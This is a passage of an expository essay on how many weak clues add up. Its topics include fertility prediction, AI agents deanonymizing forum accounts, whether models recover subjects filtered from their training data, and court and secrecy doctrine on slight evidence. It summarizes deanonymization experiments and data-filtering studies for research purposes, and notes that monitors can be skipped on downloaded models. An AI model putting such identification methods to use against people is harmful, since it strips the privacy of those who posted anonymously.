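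Chance also limits any forecast of births, because couples who start trying on the same day may conceive months or years apart. Sivak and colleagues simulated a population in which everyone kept to their intentions and only conception, pregnancy loss and failed contraception depended on chance. Even then, the best possible score on the survey was between 0.86 and 0.94, depending mostly on how many births they attributed to failed contraception. Chance therefore explains some of the gap between 0.76 and a perfect score, but a good deal remains unexplained. Medical records, which the contest left out for privacy, might reduce the remaining gap.

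### Few predictors or many

Economists have a similar dispute about whether their forecasting problems are sparse, meaning that a few variables provide nearly all the predictive power. *Machine Learning Methods Economists Should Know About* (2019) explains that popular methods require only approximate sparsity, in which a few variables have a lot of predictive power and most have a little, but calls even this a very strong assumption.

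Domenico Giannone, Michele Lenza and Giorgio Primiceri tested the assumption in *Economic Predictions with Big Data: The Illusion of Sparsity* (2021), using six problems from macroeconomics, microeconomics and finance. Their method used the data to determine both how many variables to include and how far to shrink the weights. According to *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity* (2020), a reply to an earlier version, the method did not settle on a few variables in five of the six cases. The reply, whose title suggests doubt about this result, tests how far it depends on the probabilities the method starts with before using any data.

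Even if Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri are right, a model with many variables can beat a smaller one for two reasons. Each variable may add information of its own, as the height variants do, or the variables may be so alike that the data can't show which to keep. For example, an economist with ten business surveys that rise and fall together will get much the same forecast from averaging all ten as from picking one. Only the first reason supports the claim that many weak links are useful together, so finding that a forecast doesn't depend on just a few variables is weaker evidence for that claim than it seems.

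### Putting names to anonymous accounts

Identifying one American out of 330 million takes about 28 bits of information, and ordinary personal details quickly add up to that. A date of birth alone gives about 15 bits. Latanya Sweeney showed that zip code, date of birth and sex together single out 87% of the US population. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov later linked anonymous Netflix ratings to public profiles on the film site IMDb, using only a few of each person's film preferences.

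Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, point out that such attacks nevertheless left most anonymous accounts alone, because they needed either tidy tables of data or hours of a skilled investigator's time, which few people were worth. This protection is often called practical obscurity, meaning that the facts are available to anyone but nobody will go to the trouble of assembling them.

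To test whether AI models had ended this protection, Lermen and colleagues studied 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They used a model to remove names, links and other direct identifiers from a summary of each person's posts, then asked an AI agent with web access to identify the person. It named 226 of the 338 correctly and 25 wrongly, and mostly declined to guess about the rest. Its precision (the share of its guesses that were right) was 90%, and its recall (the share of people it correctly identified) was 67%. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

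They also tested the models on matching accounts within a fixed collection, which let them compare the models with an updated version of the Netflix method. The table shows recall with each method set so that 99% of its matches were correct.

| Task | Accounts to search | Older method | With AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a LinkedIn profile to a Hacker News account | 89,000 | 0.1% | 45.1% |
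| Match one person's posts in different film forums on Reddit | 9,781 | 0% | 2.8% |
| Match one person's Reddit posts from before and after a one-year gap | 10,000 | close to 0% | about a third |

The film task was hard because the models could use only people's opinions of films, and nearly half of the users had mentioned just one film in both sets of posts. The results are also an unusually direct measure of how clues add up. At 90% precision, the models matched 3.1% of users with one shared film and 48.1% of those with ten or more.

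A few clues might be enough to identify someone. Suppose a film someone discusses in one forum is certain to appear in their posts in the other, and 1% of other users mention it too. A match on that film then has a likelihood ratio of 100, or 6.6 bits. Two such matches would give the right account among 9,781 about even odds, and a third would raise its probability to 99%. Identifying real users takes more films, because they mostly discuss popular ones, don't always mention the same films in both forums, and tend to share tastes with other fans.

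Identification therefore differs from predicting height because it relies on clues worth several bits each. Knowing that someone likes an obscure horror film helps little with nearly every other question about them, but it is fairly strong evidence of who they are. A larger crowd also protects people less than they may expect. Going from 1,000 Hacker News accounts to 89,000 adds only about 6.5 bits to the information needed to identify someone, and recall at 90% precision fell from 68% to 55%.

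### Cheaper rather than cleverer

Lermen and colleagues think that a skilled investigator would recognize the same clues as the models, and that the models mainly reduce the cost of following them up. At $4 each, the 338 searches would cost at most $1,352. An investigator who charged $50 an hour and spent four hours on each person would cost $67,600. Similarly, the historian's archive became worth searching when reading it became cheaper.

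Some of the results suggest that better reasoning gets more out of the same clues. In the LinkedIn task, ranking the accounts by similarity found only 4.4% of the matches at 99% precision. Having a model compare the best candidates raised this to 36%, and letting it reason for longer raised it to 45%. A patient person could do the same for any one profile, but nobody would do it for a thousand profiles and 89,000 accounts. At that scale, it doesn't matter much to the people being identified whether the model made the task possible or only reduced the work involved.

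Lermen and colleagues say that the edited Hacker News profiles were much easier to identify than most anonymous accounts. People who link a forum account to their LinkedIn aren't trying to hide, and they are likely to have written more freely about their jobs and cities than someone who wants to stay anonymous. The Reddit tasks avoid this problem, but they match two halves of one account, which resemble each other more than a person's public account resembles a secret one.

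Lermen and colleagues argue that this bias inflates recall but not the rate of wrong guesses, so a match from their method is likely to be right in any setting. That doesn't quite follow, because the reliability of a match also depends on how many correct matches the method finds. Suppose the agent made the same 25 wrong guesses about 338 more careful users but correctly identified only 23 of them, a tenth as many as before. More than half of its answers would be wrong. An attacker could accept only the surest matches. Lermen and colleagues calculate that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, a version of their method could find 9% of the matches at 90% precision. But this would require no more than about one false match per million unmatched accounts, and they had only 5,000 such accounts to test it on.

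A small test on people who had been promised some privacy is therefore useful. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about how they use AI. The agent tried to identify 33 who had described their past research and named 11 of them. Lermen and colleagues judged nine of those to be right but couldn't confirm them. Nine out of 33 (27%) is well below the 67% for Hacker News, but it is still a lot for partly redacted interviews.

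### What separates the successes from the failures

Predicting an outcome or identifying a person is easier when the target doesn't change. DNA is fixed at conception, adult height changes little, and the person behind an account stays the same. But a child can lose a father or move to the basement between the ages of nine and 15. Apart from height, the most predictable outcomes in the Fragile Families data included weight, skin color, household income and whether the parents were married, all of which tend to persist from one survey to the next.

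Learning how much weight to give each clue takes a lot of data. With only a few thousand people, the geneticists would have found almost none of their 12,111 variants. But data alone aren't enough. Even with four million people in the Dutch registers, births were still hard to predict. Identifying people sometimes takes far fewer past cases, because a language model can already estimate fairly well how many people work as marine biologists or live in Denver. Those estimates can be used to weight the clues, whereas someone predicting school grades would have to learn the weights from scratch.

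The clues also have to provide largely separate information. Parents pass on variants from different chromosomes independently, so most of the height variants don't repeat one another. A family's income, neighborhood, schools and health are much more correlated, an example of the crud factor, so after the first few facts the rest may add little. Someone's employer, hometown and favorite films overlap less.

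Finally, identification benefits from an answer that can be checked. Once a model has a candidate name, it can look for other details that fit or conflict, and decline to answer if it isn't sure. The 45% recall in the LinkedIn task leaves out the people the model was unsure about. The Fragile Families teams had to make a prediction for every child and couldn't check any child's future before it happened. Letting them skip the doubtful cases might not have helped much, because the children whom every team predicted well tended to be close to the average. Height can be predicted without checking each case, at least when a forecaster has millions of past cases and accepts being off by five centimeters.

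## What AI models learn about a subject removed from their training data

Developers who don't want an AI model to know about a subject can remove documents about it from the training data, which is called data filtering. The remaining documents still bear on the subject, though mostly very weakly. If a model could combine enough of those weak links, it would learn what its developers had tried to keep from it.

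### An unnamed city

An early experiment suggested that a model can work out a fact that none of its training examples state. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) took GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old, and trained it further on five cities identified only by code names such as "City 50337". Each example gave the distance or compass direction between one of these cities and another place, nearly always a known city at least 2,000 kilometers away. The researchers shifted each distance at random by up to 200 kilometers and rounded the result, so that the model couldn't just match memorized figures. Each hidden city had 5,045 examples, none of which named it. When asked to identify the cities, the model was right 56% of the time on average. It could identify City 50337 as Paris, and it could often pick out a French dish from a list of foods from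 neighboring countries.

Treutlein and colleagues call this out-of-context reasoning because the clues were in the training data, not in the question. When they included up to 200 of the examples in the question and asked for an immediate answer, GPT-3.5 failed. It seems to have combined the clues during training.

Another of their tasks used much weaker clues. Each training example reported a single flip of a coin that landed on its favored side either 70% or 80% of the time. If the true figure is 80%, one flip gives on average only about 0.04 bits of evidence for 80% over 70%, and it takes at least 122 flips to tell the two coins apart with 90% confidence. The GPT-3.5 models were poor at stating the figure outright. But those trained on the 80% coin gave "80%" a higher probability than those trained on the 70% coin did, and this difference correctly sorted 22 of 24 models.

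The ability was unreliable. When the hidden city was Ankara, the model identified it as Istanbul, even though its clues included distances to nearby Turkish cities. Those distances should easily have ruled out Istanbul, which is about 350 kilometers from Ankara, but the model was too biased toward the more famous city. The researchers therefore used only very well-known cities in the main experiment. In a different task, the model worked out simple arithmetic rules, such as adding 14, from example inputs and outputs. It did poorly with more complicated rules and with examples that mixed two rules without naming either. GPT-4 did better on every task the researchers gave it.

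The hidden city is also an easy case, because its clues are far stronger than most clues left in a filtered library. For someone who has no idea where a city is, one distance accurate to within about 250 kilometers rules out at least 95% of the Earth's surface, which provides more than four bits of information. A handful of distances should be enough to find Paris, and the model had about 2,500, plus as many compass directions. Every clue included the city's code name, so the model didn't have to find the useful examples among millions of irrelevant ones.

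GPT-3.5's training data also included a great deal about Paris, so the model only had to attach a new label to a familiar city. A filtered model would have to reconstruct facts missing from its training data. Treutlein and colleagues themselves thought that the models of the time were unlikely to reconstruct dangerous knowledge in this way.

A year later, *Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) tested whether a model could identify something that was only described in its training data. The researchers trained GPT-4o on descriptions of three invented chatbots, but not on any conversations with them. Pangolin always answers in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The researchers then showed GPT-4o some sample replies, as if it had written them, and asked for its name. After one or more German replies, it answered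 "Pangolin" at least 84% of the time, up from 49% with none. It didn't identify the other two, and replies full of words beginning with vowels made it less likely to answer "Axolotl". The smaller GPT-4o mini identified none of the chatbots.

The descriptions of Axolotl, an invented chatbot, still had an effect. The researchers trained GPT-4o in stages to use more words beginning with vowels. In a version already trained on the descriptions, half of the words began with vowels after four stages, while a version without that training needed seven. This is only one example, but it suggests that a fact can make a related skill quicker to learn even when the model fails to use the fact directly.

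### Filtering a subject out from the start

Those experiments added clues to models already trained on a large part of the internet. A more direct test removes the subject before training begins. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens of text, with and without documents related to biological threats. Their strict filter removes any document that contains at least two of 6,178 technical terms, which excluded 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version uses a small AI classifier to check the flagged documents and keeps those that look harmless.

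The test of what the models had learned used questions about relatively harmless facts related to biological threats. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing scores 25%.

| Test | Unfiltered model | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|
| Removed subject, with all four answers shown | 43.0% | 35.4% |
| Removed subject, with each answer scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% |
| Four general tests, on average | 56.1% | 55.5% |

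About 375 million documents remained after the strict filtering. A model trained on all of them did no better than guessing on the harder version of the test, in which it can't compare the answers. Its general ability hardly changed.

The filtered model scored ten points above guessing when it could see all four answers. It may have learned some of the subject from the remaining documents, but it may also have used hints in the answer options. On the original public version of these questions, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, though subtler hints may have remained.

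The result on the harder test supports ignoring weak links less than it seems to. The unfiltered model, which was trained on the relevant documents, scored only 11 points above guessing on the same questions. A model that learns so little from a subject's own literature could hardly learn much about it from everything else, so we can't infer much from the test about what a better learner would learn from those other documents.

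O'Brien and colleagues also found that training the filtered models further on unrelated Wikipedia articles didn't improve their scores on the removed subject. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a different safeguard that scrambles how an already trained model processes a subject. This suggests that circuit breaking had only hidden the knowledge, while the filtered models had never acquired it.

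Training the filtered models on deliberately false documents about the subject often raised their test scores, though the researchers had hoped it would suppress the knowledge further. They suspect that even false text made the models familiar enough with biological concepts to exploit hints in the questions. So false statements about a subject can be relevant to a test on it, though a better score on multiple-choice questions doesn't necessarily mean that a model has learned the subject.

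Filtering did not stop the models from using information they were given. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of scientific papers. When they supplied the abstract with the question, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one. The filtered models lacked only the facts and could still read and apply a technical passage.

They also suggest why other researchers have had less success filtering out toxic language. A scientific fact is precise and appears in a small proportion of documents, so a filter can find most of them. A tendency to be rude doesn't depend on any particular fact, and a model could pick it up almost anywhere in its training data. If this explanation is right, filtering works best on subjects where a few strong links supply most of the knowledge.

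### Larger models and leftover fragments

If weak links add up for a capable enough learner, larger models should be better at recovering a removed subject. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, looked for this effect in models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They removed medicine from the training data while trying to keep biology, and compared removing whole documents with removing individual tokens. Removing tokens allows an article about growing vegetables to stay in the data without its sentence about food poisoning.

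Token filtering and document filtering both became more effective as the models grew. The largest model trained with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on questions from two sets of medical exams, but was not noticeably worse on subjects far from medicine.

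A slowdown of 7,000 doesn't mean that the model knows one seven-thousandth as much medicine, and it doesn't mean that the model has stopped learning. Suppose the error in predicting medical text falls in proportion to C⁻ᵃ for unfiltered models and C⁻ᵇ for filtered ones, where C is the amount of computing and b is smaller than a. The slowdown then grows in proportion to

C^(1 − b/a).

If b is half of a, a hundred times as much compute makes the slowdown ten times as large, even though the filtered model keeps improving. A larger filtered model learns more about medical text from the rest of its training data, but an unfiltered model of the same size learns so much faster from medical text that it pulls further ahead.

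The difference between the two filters suggests that much of what document filtering fails to remove is stray pieces of medicine rather than distant facts. Rathi and Radford also mislabeled some tokens at random, and when the filter was otherwise accurate, even a few extra errors made it much less effective. As an older example, they mention that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from short passages quoted in English documents. Such passages are rare, but each one is strong evidence about French.

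Their filter looks for medical knowledge, so it could miss text that improves a model's medical ability without looking medical. They also warn that the trend could reverse in much more capable models, which might learn a subject from a few surviving passages or from examples they find with a search tool.

A model can learn much about a removed subject from closely related ones. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model whose training data excluded documents about the programming language Rust. Its accuracy on the terms in Rust documents was 0.517, compared with 0.764 for an unfiltered model. Rust has much in common with other programming languages, so a model trained on those can predict a lot of it. Ordinary English probably accounts for some of the 0.517, so measuring how much the other programming languages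 contributed would also require the score of a model trained without any code.

Filtering sometimes has little effect because the models would have learned little about the subject anyway. In *Under the Influence* (2026), removing the documents that supported particular facts reduced small models' accuracy on those facts by only 3.2 to 3.7 percentage points. But even the unfiltered models did badly on the full set of facts, and in one of the two comparisons the unfiltered model had learned only 52 facts that the filtered model hadn't. The small drop therefore doesn't show that the filtered models inferred the facts from other documents.

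### Viral proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model learns by guessing hidden letters in these strings. Databases record which organism each protein came from, so a filter can remove a group of proteins more cleanly than a topic from web pages. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data and measured how much other proteins could make up for the loss. Their models ranged from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and the full training set had about 49.5 million proteins.

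The narrowest filter removed about 56,000 proteins from families of viruses that infect humans. A wider filter removed all 435,000 viral proteins. The widest also removed 1.9 million proteins that don't come from viruses but share at least 30% of their sequence with a viral one, for a total of about 2.4 million, or 4.8% of the data.

Maiwald and colleagues measured the damage by the models' loss, which is higher when a model assigns lower probability to the hidden letters. In models with 650 million parameters, the narrowest filter raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.102 nats per letter (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The widest filter removed 42 times as many proteins but raised the loss by 0.161 nats per letter, only about 1.6 times as much.

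The average protein in the small group mattered about 70 times as much as the average protein in the rest, which people could cite as a reason to dismiss weak links. But a large part of the damage comes from a single family of viruses that every filter removed. The unfiltered models predicted that family unusually well, so their performance on it had further to fall. If the models had learned all viruses equally well, the wider filters might have looked much more damaging by comparison.

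For the other side, the important point is that the additional proteins still increased the damage by more than half. Most of them weren't even viral. The effect of removing these non-viral relatives also grew faster with the size of the model than the effect of removing the viral proteins did:

| Parameters | Rise in loss without viral proteins (nats) | Further rise without non-viral relatives (nats) | Relatives' share of the damage |
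|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | 0.0005 | too small to tell |
| 35 million | 0.019 | 0.0007 | too small to tell |
| 150 million | 0.074 | 0.012 | 14% |
| 650 million | 0.125 | 0.036 | 22% |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | 0.086 | 33% |

The average viral protein mattered about 27 times as much as the average relative at 150 million parameters, but only nine times as much at 3 billion. This is probably the best evidence from any of the filtering experiments that more capable models learn more from weaker links. But it comes from a single training run for each model, and the relatives are similar to viral proteins by design, so the table gives no evidence that a model could learn about viruses from an arbitrary protein.

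More distant links made almost no difference. Removing every viral protein changed the loss on non-viral proteins by at most 0.008 nats. When the filter removed only some families of viruses, the 650-million-parameter model predicted most of the remaining families about as well as before. This is encouraging for proposals such as Biosecurity Data Levels, which would restrict access to only the most sensitive pathogen data.

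In a second test, the models predicted how mutations would affect a protein. The score is the correlation between a model's ranking of the mutations and laboratory measurements. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the unfiltered models' scores on viral proteins rose by 0.196. The scores of the models trained without viral proteins rose by 0.071, or 36% as much. On non-viral proteins, the filtered models improved 99% as much as the unfiltered ones.

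The missing 64% supports people who think that distant facts can't replace near ones. The filtered models had 49 million other proteins to learn from, including all the non-viral relatives, and still missed most of the improvement. The 99% supports the same side, because it means the models lost almost nothing on other proteins when they couldn't learn from viral ones. But models trained without any viral proteins still predicted viral mutations better as they got larger, and only what they learned from other proteins can explain that.

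The 36% average is very uncertain because there were only 31 viral tests, and its confidence interval runs from 13% to 60%. The loss also varied widely between viruses. It was large here too for the family that dominated the first test, but almost zero for two others. For those two, other proteins may have been good substitutes, or the unfiltered model may have learned little about them from their own proteins.

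Maiwald and colleagues then trained the 3-billion-parameter models further on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins, which the filter would have allowed. They tested the models on viral proteins before and after.

| Model | Before the extra training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0.257 | 0.305 |
| Filtered | 0.141 | 0.214 |
| Gap | 0.116 | 0.091 |

The filtered model gained 0.073 from the training, which closed 63% of its original 0.116 gap with the unfiltered model. But the same training also improved the unfiltered model, and when both models had received it, the filtered model had closed only 22% of the gap. On 16 other viral tests, chosen to have no close relatives in the training data, the filtered model closed 33% of the gap with the original unfiltered model and 20% when both had received the training.

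The lower figures are the right ones for judging whether the permitted measurements replaced the missing viral data, and they suggest that most of the loss remained. The higher figures matter if the concern is that a model will reach a certain level of ability. If a score of 0.2 makes a model dangerous, a model that reaches it is dangerous even if an unfiltered model would have scored 0.3. Maiwald and colleagues don't identify any such level, and they stress that their tests measure ability with viral proteins, not the capacity to cause harm.

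The extra training gave the filtered model practice at ranking mutations. This may have helped it use what it had already learned from other proteins, without teaching it anything about viruses. That would still support the view that weak links matter, because the information would have been in the permitted data and a test given before the extra training would have missed it.

Filtering does not last once someone supplies the removed data, because further training on them restores the lost ability.

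### Whether a reasoning agent would recover more

The language models in *Deep Ignorance* answered single questions without reasoning through them first, and a protein model can't reason in words. An AI agent that can think about a problem for hours might infer more from the same training data. It could recall a principle from one field and a measurement from another, and combine them to reach a conclusion that isn't in any document.

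How much of a removed subject a model could work out depends on what kind of knowledge the developers removed. A model that had read nothing about pendulums could probably derive the formula for their swing from the laws of motion, but one that had read nothing about France couldn't work out its president's name, because nothing else it knew would depend on the answer. Most practical skills require both arbitrary facts like this one and methods that a model could derive. O'Brien and colleagues mostly tested factual recall, so their results probably hold up better in stronger models for facts than for methods.

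The evidence on model size is mixed. Filtering did more damage in larger models, in both medicine and proteins, which suggests that stronger models won't automatically recover what was removed. But the non-viral relatives also mattered more in larger models, and the largest model in any of these filtering experiments had only about 7 billion parameters. The leading models and the reasoning methods built on them are far more capable. Models trained only on historical text, which have had little success with modern subjects, are similarly small by today's standards.

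In a better experiment, researchers would remove a harmless subject from the training data of a much larger model, then give the model days to work on problems in that subject with access to every permitted document. They would have to choose a subject in which they could check the answers. As with the historical models, they would also need to compare the model with an unfiltered one of the same size and search the training data carefully for leaked documents.

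Tools change the problem more than reasoning does. An agent that can search the web doesn't have to reconstruct a missing fact from weak links if it can find a page that states it. In the tests with supplied abstracts, even a filtered model of modest ability could use such a page. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds little here, because a person could use the same search tool without it. That seems too reassuring for subjects where the hard part is finding and combining many scattered pages, which the experiments on anonymous accounts showed AI models can now do cheaply. A developer can limit what its own agents retrieve, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving only trusted users access to a model connected to a library of the removed material.

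Rathi and Radford think that filtering would remain useful even if advanced models could work out a removed subject by reasoning. A model trained on the subject can give an answer in a sentence, while one that has to derive it may write pages of reasoning, which gives a monitoring system many more chances to detect what the user wants. But monitoring works only when the developer runs the model, because people who download a model can run it without the monitor.

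## How courts and secrecy rules treat facts of slight relevance

Trial judges regularly have to decide whether a jury should hear a fact that bears only slightly on the case. Officials who guard government secrets have to decide whether a harmless-looking fact would help an adversary who already knows a good deal. In the United States, both assume that slight facts can add up. But trial judges also weigh a fact's value against the trouble it causes, while secrecy law has often treated a slight connection as enough reason to keep a fact secret.

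### A low bar for relevance and a separate test of worth

Under Rule 401 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, evidence is relevant if it has "any tendency" to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. This is close to Keynes's definition, and the 51/49 clue would qualify. In notes printed with the U.S. Code's *Rules of Evidence* (2011), the drafting committee explains that relevance is a relation between a piece of evidence and the point someone wants to prove, not a property of the evidence itself. Whether the relation exists depends on background knowledge from experience or science.

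The committee thought any stricter test "unworkable and unrealistic" and quoted a saying from an evidence treatise, "A brick is not a wall." Suppose a man on trial for shooting someone bought a revolver shortly before the shooting. The purchase is far from proving he did it, since most people who buy revolvers shoot nobody. The jury may still hear about it, because it makes his guilt somewhat more probable. Whether all the evidence together is enough to convict him is a separate question. A textbook chapter, *§ 9.03 "Relevancy" Defined*, compares building a case from several weak pieces of evidence to baseball, where a team can score with three singles instead of a home run.

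Rule 403 then lets the judge exclude relevant evidence if dangers such as unfair prejudice, confusion, delay or needless repetition "substantially" outweigh its value. *§ 9.05 Rule 403 "Balancing"* calls this the most important rule in evidence law, because in theory it applies to every item of evidence. If the value and these dangers are about equal, the jury hears the evidence. The committee also suggests considering whether a party could prove the same point another way. For example, a tenth witness to the color of a car adds little after nine others have agreed on it.

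Suppose each of 1,000 independent witnesses can say whether a different 51/49 clue appeared, and each needs ten minutes. If the claim is true, about 510 will say yes and 490 no. The noes cancel all but 20 of the yeses, which raise an even chance to only about 69%, and hearing everyone would take 28 six-hour days in court. A judge could accept that the testimony was relevant and still refuse to hear it because of the delay. If a statistician could reliably summarize it all in ten minutes, it would be well worth hearing. Under a stricter Rule 401, the judge would have excluded every witness before anyone thought of the summary, just as someone who tested the market trader's clues one at a time would have discarded them all. The official comments on Tennessee Courts' *Rule 401* also endorse a lenient test of relevance, with a later rule for the practical difficulties.

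### Proof from several doubtful facts

In April 1985 thieves took a trailer containing more than 32,000 blank videocassettes from a freight yard in Illinois. Within days Guy Huddleston was offering large numbers of them at $2.75 to $3 each, although they had cost $4.53 to make. He said he hadn't known they were stolen.

To show that he had, prosecutors called a store owner who had bought 38 new televisions from him that February for $28 each. They also called an undercover FBI agent to whom he had tried to sell $20,000 worth of stolen appliances for $8,000. Everything came from the same supplier, Leroy Wesby. But prosecutors had no direct proof that the televisions were stolen, and under their theory the sale was relevant only if the televisions were stolen. An appeals court at first overturned the conviction because the only evidence of theft it saw was the low price and the lack of a bill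 of sale.

The appeals court later reversed itself, and the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the conviction in *Huddleston v. United States* (1988). The justices held that the trial judge could let the jury hear about the televisions without being convinced they were stolen, as long as a reasonable jury could find this more likely than not. The judge had to consider all the evidence together, including the stolen tapes and appliances. The Court wrote that facts too weak to prove a point separately "may in cumulation prove it."

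Invented probabilities can show how the opinion's reasoning works, though the opinion itself contains none. Suppose the odds that a stranger's cheap televisions are stolen start at 1 to 4. If a price this low is twice as likely for stolen goods, and a missing bill of sale one and a half times as likely, the odds become 3 to 4, or 43%, which isn't enough. If Wesby's other two shipments are also five times as likely to be stolen if the televisions were, the odds rise to 15 to 4, or 79%. The two shipments count as one clue because a single dishonest supplier would explain both.

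The justices recognized that a jury might convict Huddleston for selling the televisions, or because he seemed like a bad man. They relied on Rule 403 to keep out evidence whose value didn't justify that danger, and on judges to tell jurors, if a party asked, what they could use the evidence for.

In 1913, the American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore published a method for tracking such combinations. A lawyer numbers every fact and inference in a case and charts them, drawing lines from each one to whatever it supports, until the lines meet at the fact in dispute. Marks on the lines show how strong the lawyer thinks each step is. In a chart of Huddleston's trial, lines from the low price and the missing bill of sale would lead to "the televisions were stolen," then to "Huddleston knew what kind of goods Wesby supplied," and finally to "he knew the tapes were stolen."

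A chart like this makes it easier to see that a long argument rests on one doubtful step, or that two apparently separate lines of evidence depend on the same witness. But Wigmore had no formula for combining the strengths, so two lawyers could draw the same chart and reach different conclusions.

### Harmless facts as pieces of a mosaic

Officials call it the "mosaic theory" when they say that harmless-looking facts may need to stay secret because an adversary could combine them. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, calls the idea uncontroversial as a statement about the world, but says people usually offer it as an argument. The argument's most important success concerned the CIA's research from 1953 to 1966 on controlling human behavior, in which some researchers secretly gave people LSD.

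In 1977 a lawyer, John Sims, and a doctor, Sidney Wolfe, used the Freedom of Information Act to ask the CIA who had done this research. The act entitles people to government records unless an exemption applies. At least 185 researchers at 80 institutions had taken part. The CIA released the grant proposals and contracts, and named the 59 institutions that had agreed to be named. It withheld the names of the other 21 and of all the researchers.

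In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the CIA's decisions to withhold the names of the researchers and their institutions. The majority ruled that the researchers were "intelligence sources," which the CIA's director could by law keep secret. The director could also withhold the institutions' names, because someone familiar with the project could often use them to identify the researchers.

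That seems plausible, but the institution's name is a strong clue. Suppose 16,000 scientists could have done a particular study and 20 of them worked at that institution. Identifying the researcher takes about 14 bits of information, and the institution's name supplies 9.6 of them. The published grant proposal, which describes the work, might well supply the rest. The case therefore involved combining two or three strong clues, so it is poor evidence of what an adversary could do with thousands of weak ones.

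The government still has a serious case for withholding even weaker clues. As the Department of Justice argued in its brief, protecting a source means also withholding innocent-looking facts that a hostile intelligence service could use to identify the source. Officials can't know everything such a service already knows, and a fact that means nothing to a newspaper reader may be the last one a foreign analyst needs. Wrongly releasing a fact is also worse than wrongly withholding it, because officials can release a fact later but can't take one back. Even explaining the danger to a court may reveal the secret.

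Intelligence agencies have good reason to believe that others combine public facts, because they do it themselves. General Hoyt Vandenberg, who ran the CIA's predecessor, told Congress that about 80% of intelligence should come from open sources such as books, newspapers and radio. Their worry is more reasonable now than in 1985, since AI models can cheaply identify many people behind anonymous accounts.

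Justice Thurgood Marshall accepted that the CIA could withhold facts that would lead to a confidential source. But he objected that the majority had protected every source, whether or not it needed confidentiality, along with anything that might point to one. He called the protected class "boundless," since nearly everything in the CIA's files, even road maps and telephone books, could reveal something about where it gets information. Under the majority's reading, the CIA wouldn't have to show that disclosure would do any harm, though under the exemption for classified documents it would have had to persuade a court that it could reasonably expect some damage.

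Marshall seems right about this. The majority's rule works like Rule 401 without Rule 403. At trial, once a fact has a slight connection to the case, a judge weighs its value against the harm it could do. In *Sims*, a slight connection was enough to withhold a fact, and the agency that wanted secrecy did the weighing. The majority said judges should defer to the director because they don't see the "whole picture."

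Section 1.7(e) of Executive Order 13526, President Obama's 2009 order on classified information, let officials classify a collection of unclassified items if it revealed a connection that the separate items did not, and if that connection met the usual standard for classification. The standard required an official to be able to identify or describe the damage to national security. For example, officials could classify a list of a navy's fuel orders, canceled leave and harbor bookings if each item was harmless alone but together they revealed when a submarine would sail.

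As with the two private coin tosses, the information is in the combination. Because the rule requires officials to know what the collection reveals, a claim made under it is much easier to check than a general fear that facts might form a mosaic. The rule helps less when an adversary holds the other pieces and officials can only guess what they are.

### An argument that always applies

In 2005 David Pozen, then a law student, wrote an influential criticism of the mosaic theory for the *Yale Law Journal*. In an interview for WNYC Studios' *Sum of its parts*, he argued that the theory is too broad and especially open to abuse, because people combine facts everywhere. Almost any fact could belong to some mosaic, so an agency can use the theory to withhold almost anything. The theory is also hard to test. If an agency releases a fact and nothing bad happens, it can say that the adversary hasn't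 found the related facts yet. If it withholds the fact, nobody learns whether the danger was real.

Pozen said that only one requester had rebutted the theory in a freedom-of-information case. That is good evidence that courts deferred to the government, but not that the government's fears were unfounded, because deferential courts would rule for agencies in nearly every case whether or not the fears were justified. According to Just Security, the government has relied on the theory more often since the September 11 attacks. Charles Davis, who studies government secrecy, told the Defense Media Network that he found the theory's spread across agencies disturbing.

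Officials' predictions of harm have sometimes been wrong. In 1971 Solicitor General Erwin Griswold asked the Supreme Court to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. *National Security Secrecy* (2017) quotes his later admission that he had never seen "any trace of a threat" from their publication. But this is only one case, and it involved whole documents instead of scattered fragments. An enemy that had learned something useful would also have had good reason to hide it.

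### What a court could require as proof

Judges can ask for proof without making the secret public. The Department of Justice (1989) describes a case in which a trial judge found the CIA's public statements inadequate, then read a secret statement and the documents themselves in private before ruling for the agency. The appeals court, relying on *Sims*, said it could not "second-guess" the CIA. Private review lets the agency explain itself without helping the enemy, but it does little good if the judge must accept whatever explanation the agency gives.

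A more demanding judge could require the agency to identify the secret at risk and the other facts an adversary has or could probably get. The agency would then have to show, step by step as in a Wigmore chart, how someone could infer the secret from those facts, and what the disputed fact adds to what is already public. If it can't describe one plausible chain of inference, it is relying only on the possibility that one exists, which could be said of any fact.

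An agency could also test whether a disputed fact helps analysts uncover a secret by giving two similar groups the same public records and only one group the fact. In *Sims*, the CIA could have tried this with the 59 institutions it had already named. If analysts identified two of 50 researchers without the institutions' names and 20 with them, a judge would have good reason to keep the other 21 institutions' names secret. If the names made no difference, that would be weaker evidence that disclosure is safe, because a foreign service may have better analysts and secret information of its own.

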